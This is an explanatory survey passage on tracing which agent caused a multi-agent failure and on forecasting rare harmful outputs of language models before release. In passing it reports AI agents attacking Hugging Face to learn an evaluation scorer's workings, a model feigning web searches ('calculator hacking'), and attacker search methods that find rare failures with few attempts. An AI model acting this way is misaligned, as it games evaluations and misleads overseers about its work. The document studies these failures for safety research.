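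EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where someone corrected it. A separate analysis looks for loops. The tracing and the loop analysis together produce at most four candidate steps, and the model chooses the one whose correction seems most likely to have prevented the failure.

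Removing tracing from EMFA cut its accuracy at finding the exact step on the Magentic-One logs from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops made little difference on those logs, but it cut accuracy on the short logs from 50% to 33.3%.

Both methods include rules about which agent to blame when, for example, a planner forgets a requirement and another agent then ignores it. Some such rule is necessary, but if it matches the annotators' habits, it will raise a method's score without making the method better at finding causes.

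### The best results so far

Every figure in the next table is for naming the exact agent or the exact step. "Answer known" indicates whether the method saw the correct answer to the team's question.

| Data | Method | Answer known | Agent | Exact step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | CHIEF | Yes | 76.8% | 52.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Who&When, short logs | EMFA | No | 66.7% | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
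| Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Not stated | 65.1% | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | FAMAS | Yes | 62.1% | 41.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | EMFA | No | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | Not stated | 78.6% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Full records and short reruns | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |

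The results with simple prompts come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that much of the progress since 2025 comes from better language models, because a recent model with a simple prompt does about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. EMFA, however, scored lower with each of three other models its developers tried, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, perhaps because they had developed its prompts with GPT-4o.

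Small differences in the table mean little because the scores rest on few logs. EMFA beat CHIEF on the Magentic-One logs by 32.8% to 29.3%, a difference of two logs (19 against 17). The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so their 39.3% would be 11 of the 28 long logs, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 58%. Who&When has been public since 2025, so the newest models may have been trained on its labels.

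FAMAS does unusually well on the long logs because it gathers new evidence. It reruns the failed task many times and looks for actions that correlate with failure, so it needs the correct answer to tell which runs failed. According to Wang and colleagues, it used about 430,000 tokens per Magentic-One log, eight times as many as CHIEF. On the short logs it found the exact step only 23.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues think only longer runs provide enough data for its statistics.

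### Whether anyone tested the corrections

All these percentages measure agreement with labels that people assigned by reading logs. The Who&When experts judged which correction would have made each run succeed, without rerunning the agents to check. Most of the methods also judge corrections without testing them. EMFA asks a model whether a repair would have worked, CHIEF reasons over its graph without replaying the run, and DCFA uses "LLM-mediated approximate interventions", in which a model estimates what a correction would change. In MP-Bench, a model scores how reasonable the proposed better actions are by comparing them with the experts' proposals.

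FAMAS does rerun the system, but it looks for correlations across whole runs. It does not correct one step and observe the result.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a real test. Their program proposes up to three candidate steps and what each should have produced. It restarts the run at a candidate step, changes the request to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This identified the exact step in about six more of the 220 runs than reading alone did.

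They reran only three steps rather than the whole remaining task. Many failures, they explain, come from design flaws that would spoil the run even after a correction, and longer reruns add more chance variation. Both reasons are sensible, but a three-step rerun can't establish that a correction would have turned failure into success. In the hotel example, a rerun from step 3 would show the Calculator arriving at 630 euros but would stop before the team answered. The altered request may also help only because it gives the agent extra guidance. A harmless change to the same request would be a useful control for this. Jiang and colleagues used a similar control, reordered notes, when they corrupted an assistant's memory.

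A full test would run each of the 58 Magentic-One tasks 20 times with the labelled step corrected and 20 times without the correction. These 2,320 runs would be feasible, since Zhou and colleagues made more than 29,000 for their study of faulty messages. The main obstacle is that the websites the agents visited may have changed. Chen and colleagues supply a runnable copy of the system with each of their logs, which partly solves this problem for future runs.

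Until someone does this, an accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret. Correcting the named step might also have saved the run in some cases scored as wrong, and changed nothing in some scored as right.

### Inside a model that attributes failures

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it in their answers. They recorded the numbers computed inside seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) as each model read a log. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish the responsible step from the others.

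On the short logs, the probes found the exact step 37% to 48% of the time, depending on the model, while the best of three prompts found it 11% to 24% of the time with the same models. On the Magentic-One logs, the probes found it 18% to 29% of the time and the prompts 4% to 18%.

The researchers also tried to get this information into the models' answers. They identified the parts of the network that gave the most weight to the responsible step, and added a signal from them to other parts that most influenced the written answer. Every model then did better than it had with the best prompt, on both kinds of log. For instance, the smallest model's score on the short logs rose from 23.8% to 38.1%.

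The probe's advantage over prompting doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the models identify the responsible step internally but don't report it. The probe learned from labelled logs and the prompted model did not, so the probe could have picked up regularities in the labels, such as that mistakes in Magentic-One tend to come early. A probe given only each step's position in the log would show how much of the gain comes from position alone. The improved answers are better evidence that the network contains useful information, although choosing which parts to connect also required labelled logs.

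### An agent's own explanation

An engineer can also ask the failed agent why it acted as it did. The answer may be useful, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates its explanation from the record and the question, and the record does not contain everything that influenced the original choice.

In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, for example, rounding led the model to give Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York" in eight of 1,000 runs. If asked why, the model might reply that more readers know the city than the borough. But that reason applied equally to the other 992 runs, so it can't explain why these eight differed.

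Reasoning that an agent writes before acting is better evidence, because the model reads it while choosing the action, so it can affect the choice. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR based this partly on records of the agents' reasoning, along with records of their behaviour. Written reasoning can still be misleading, since an agent might have taken the same action whatever it had written. Engineers can test this by deleting or changing the reasoning and running the step again.

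An explanation given afterwards is most useful when it includes something engineers can check. Suppose the Checker in the hotel example says it did not open the page because its instructions described the price as already verified. With a full record, an engineer can see whether the instructions did so. If they did not, the explanation is false. The Uber operator's account of what she had been doing also turned out to be false when investigators compared it with electronic records.

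If the sentence is there, the engineer can rerun step 7 with and without it. Suppose the Checker skips the page in 80% of runs with the sentence and 20% of runs without it. About ten runs of each would usually be enough to reveal a difference this large. By Tian and Pearl's lower limit, the sentence would then have caused at least three quarters of the skipped checks in the runs that included it. The engineer would have good reason to delete it, and fairly good reason to believe that it caused this particular failure.

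## Estimating failures of language models too rare to appear in tests

Failure attribution can begin only after a model has failed, but a developer wants to know before release how often it will fail. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing one such answer, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 of them daily. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the developer would need to run about 3 million tests, which is as many requests as the service receives in 43 minutes.

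If none of the 10,000 tests produces a dangerous answer, they rule out only failure rates above about three in 10,000. At that rate, the service could still produce 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. The model may fail every time on one request in a million and never on the others, or it may have the same tiny chance of failing on every request, because the program picks each token partly at random. Real models probably combine the two, and the estimation methods differ in which one they measure.

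### Searching for the rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend only on the input. Their models always picked the highest-scoring token, so a given input either produced the output or did not. The models had only one, two or four layers of processing, whereas large models have dozens. The "failure" was a harmless event in which a particular token came next after a random input, such as a string of unrelated English words. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

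They compared two families of methods. The first uses importance sampling, as in the simulated traffic, to favour inputs likely to produce the output. It finds these inputs by calculating how much each possible token change would raise that output's score. One version adjusts each position in the input separately. Another moves from input to input, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that produce the output only in combination.

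The second family, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers the model computes internally and does not need to find an input that produces the output. As a simplified example, suppose the output appears only when two internal quantities are both unusually large, and each is large for one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each will be large six or seven times, but probably never both at once. The method treats the two quantities as independent and pairs every observed value of one with every observed value of the other. About 43 of the 4.3 billion pairs are large in both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. If large values of the two never occur together, this estimate is too high.

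Both families did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output. If a model misbehaves only after a particular password, the search will probably find nothing, giving an estimated probability of zero.

Wu and Hilton's comparison also helped the methods by adjusting each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not know these probabilities. They tested a new extrapolation method, also on models with one, two and four layers, and found that the ranking of methods depends on how much each type of error counts. Their method was more accurate on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally.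 Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted much more.

Other researchers have since applied importance sampling to the model's own random choices, using a less safe version of it that often gives harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues draw answers from an unsafe model and weight them to reflect how likely the model under test is to give them. They report estimates of probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a similar saving for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk of a given request, so a developer still has to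 know which requests people will send.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a sample of requests and measure each one's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it draws out the bad output. Two requests may both get a refusal when tested once, even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing out the bad output and the other has a one-in-100 chance. A program can calculate this probability for a particular sentence in a single pass, using the model's token probabilities, but for a broader behaviour it has to sample many answers to the same request.

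The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set. For each, estimate S(ψ), the share of requests that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores.
4. The riskiest of n requests should score about as high as the level that one request in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
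5. Convert this score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, gives the straight line. Jones and colleagues argue that language models should follow this pattern, but the main support for it is how well the forecasts work.

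On this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues in the same way:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
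| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 100 million | 30% |

From the same line, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of n requests once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i. This chance can be high even if no single request is very risky. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output.

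Tests of the method mainly used Claude models from 2024. In the first set of experiments, another model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. In the second, a model received about 100,000 different sets of instructions to act as, for example, a medical or sales assistant, and then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

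| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Dangerous information: share of requests above a threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 tests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions that lead to one | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,500 |

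For dangerous information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the typical error of a factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, so most errors were on the cautious side.

The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When no test request had a probability above 50% but a later request did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

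The longest extrapolations covered slightly less than three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 requests to 90,000. Checking longer ones would require millions or billions of requests. A forecast from 1,000 tests to a day's traffic of 100 million, as in the last row of the example, covers five orders of magnitude.

### Kinds of request that the tests lack

The forecast assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the requests received in service. The experiments on dangerous information were designed so that this was true. The requests about each substance were also fairly uniform, because one model wrote them from the same instructions.

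Real requests are more varied. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to forecast the risk that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They split the prompts at random, so a change in users cannot explain the error.

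A rare kind of request can mislead an estimate that extrapolates from the highest test scores. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million, and all the failures come from one kind of request, which makes up one request in 100,000 and draws out a dangerous answer one time in ten. A set of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of containing no such request. The ten highest scores then all come from other kinds of request, so a line fitted to them contains no information about the dangerous kind.

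The error can grow further if the mix of requests changes. Suppose a popular app starts sending the dangerous kind of request, and these rise to one in 1,000 of all requests. The service would then give 10,000 dangerous answers a day instead of 100, even with the same model. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of such a change on a model that had to keep a password secret. When the test set contained only the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and the larger set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. They also prove that, with enough requests, two sources that are nearly identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their riskiest requests.

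Importance sampling over inputs has the same weakness, because its weights depend on how likely each input is in service. Wu and Hilton knew each input's exact probability because they had defined the random source of their inputs, but nobody knows exactly how likely people are to type a given input. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also used an artificial source, which turns random numbers into strings of tokens, to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the source, and Eshra and colleagues warn that they do not show how common such answers are in service. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same inputs.

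Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train the model so that a line through its highest test scores also predicts its highest scores on a larger set. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. Without a safeguard, however, the training also raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of their method therefore ignores any correction that would raise a request's risk. Another version, which changes the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts about threefold. They have tried the training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

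### People who search for failures

Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who do not learn from failed attempts, and acknowledge that real attackers may do so. Anthropic, where most of them work, describes a trick that fails against a model in thousands of tests but succeeds after perhaps a million attempts once the model is deployed. An attacker who learns from each answer may need far fewer attempts.

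The estimation method that Eshra and colleagues use can make such a search much faster. It sends a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, and makes small changes to them. It accepts a changed prompt only if the answer is still above the cut-off length, then raises the cut-off and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, six stages find prompts that random sampling would produce once in a million draws. With 100 prompts per stage, that takes about 600 requests, whereas random sampling would need a million on average.

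An attacker can do something similar whenever the model's answers show how close an attempt came to succeeding, for example when the model refuses only part of a request. A failure rate of one in a million for ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of the risk from attackers. A developer would learn more by measuring how many attempts skilled attackers need, although that number may change as they find new techniques.

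### Forecasts compared with failures in service

No developer appears to have published a comparison of extrapolated forecasts like these with failures after release. In the closest work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast more common failures by counting them. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and let the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks the answers the new model gives in actual use.

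The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The GPT-5.4 test was the strictest, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the deployment results. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption for eight.

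The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations.

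This suggests that ordinary changes in use only moderately affect forecasts of fairly common failures. But the rarest misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 comparison occurred about twice per 100,000 answers, over 20 times as often as a one-in-a-million failure. A much rarer failure may depend on a single kind of request, whose share can change greatly without visibly changing overall use.

A failure can be counted only if it appears in the sample, so Williams and colleagues suggest using a form of importance sampling to include more of the risky conversations. Measuring rare failures also requires a more accurate grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, it will report about ten false alarms for every real failure.

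### Agents that change their own inputs

Representative inputs are even harder to obtain for agents, because what an agent reads at each step depends on what it did before. Suppose one task in 1,000 leaves an agent locked out of a file it needs, and each attempt to get in has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage. An agent that gives up after 100 attempts causes damage in about 10% of lockouts, or one task in 10,000. A more persistent successor that gives up after 1,000 attempts causes damage in 63% of lockouts, or about one task in 1,600. The risk per attempt is the same, but the older agent's records don't represent the successor's inputs because they contain nothing past the 100th attempt.

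The simulation by Williams and colleagues normally generates only the next answer, so it would miss this difference. They also tested a way to simulate longer tasks, using records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model imitated the tools' replies. To make these replies realistic, the researchers gave that model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services. A separate judging model was then shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

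A realistic reply may still differ from the one the real system would have given. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the old one. In the lockout example, the record could supply replies to the first 100 attempts, but the imitating model would have to generate the next 900.
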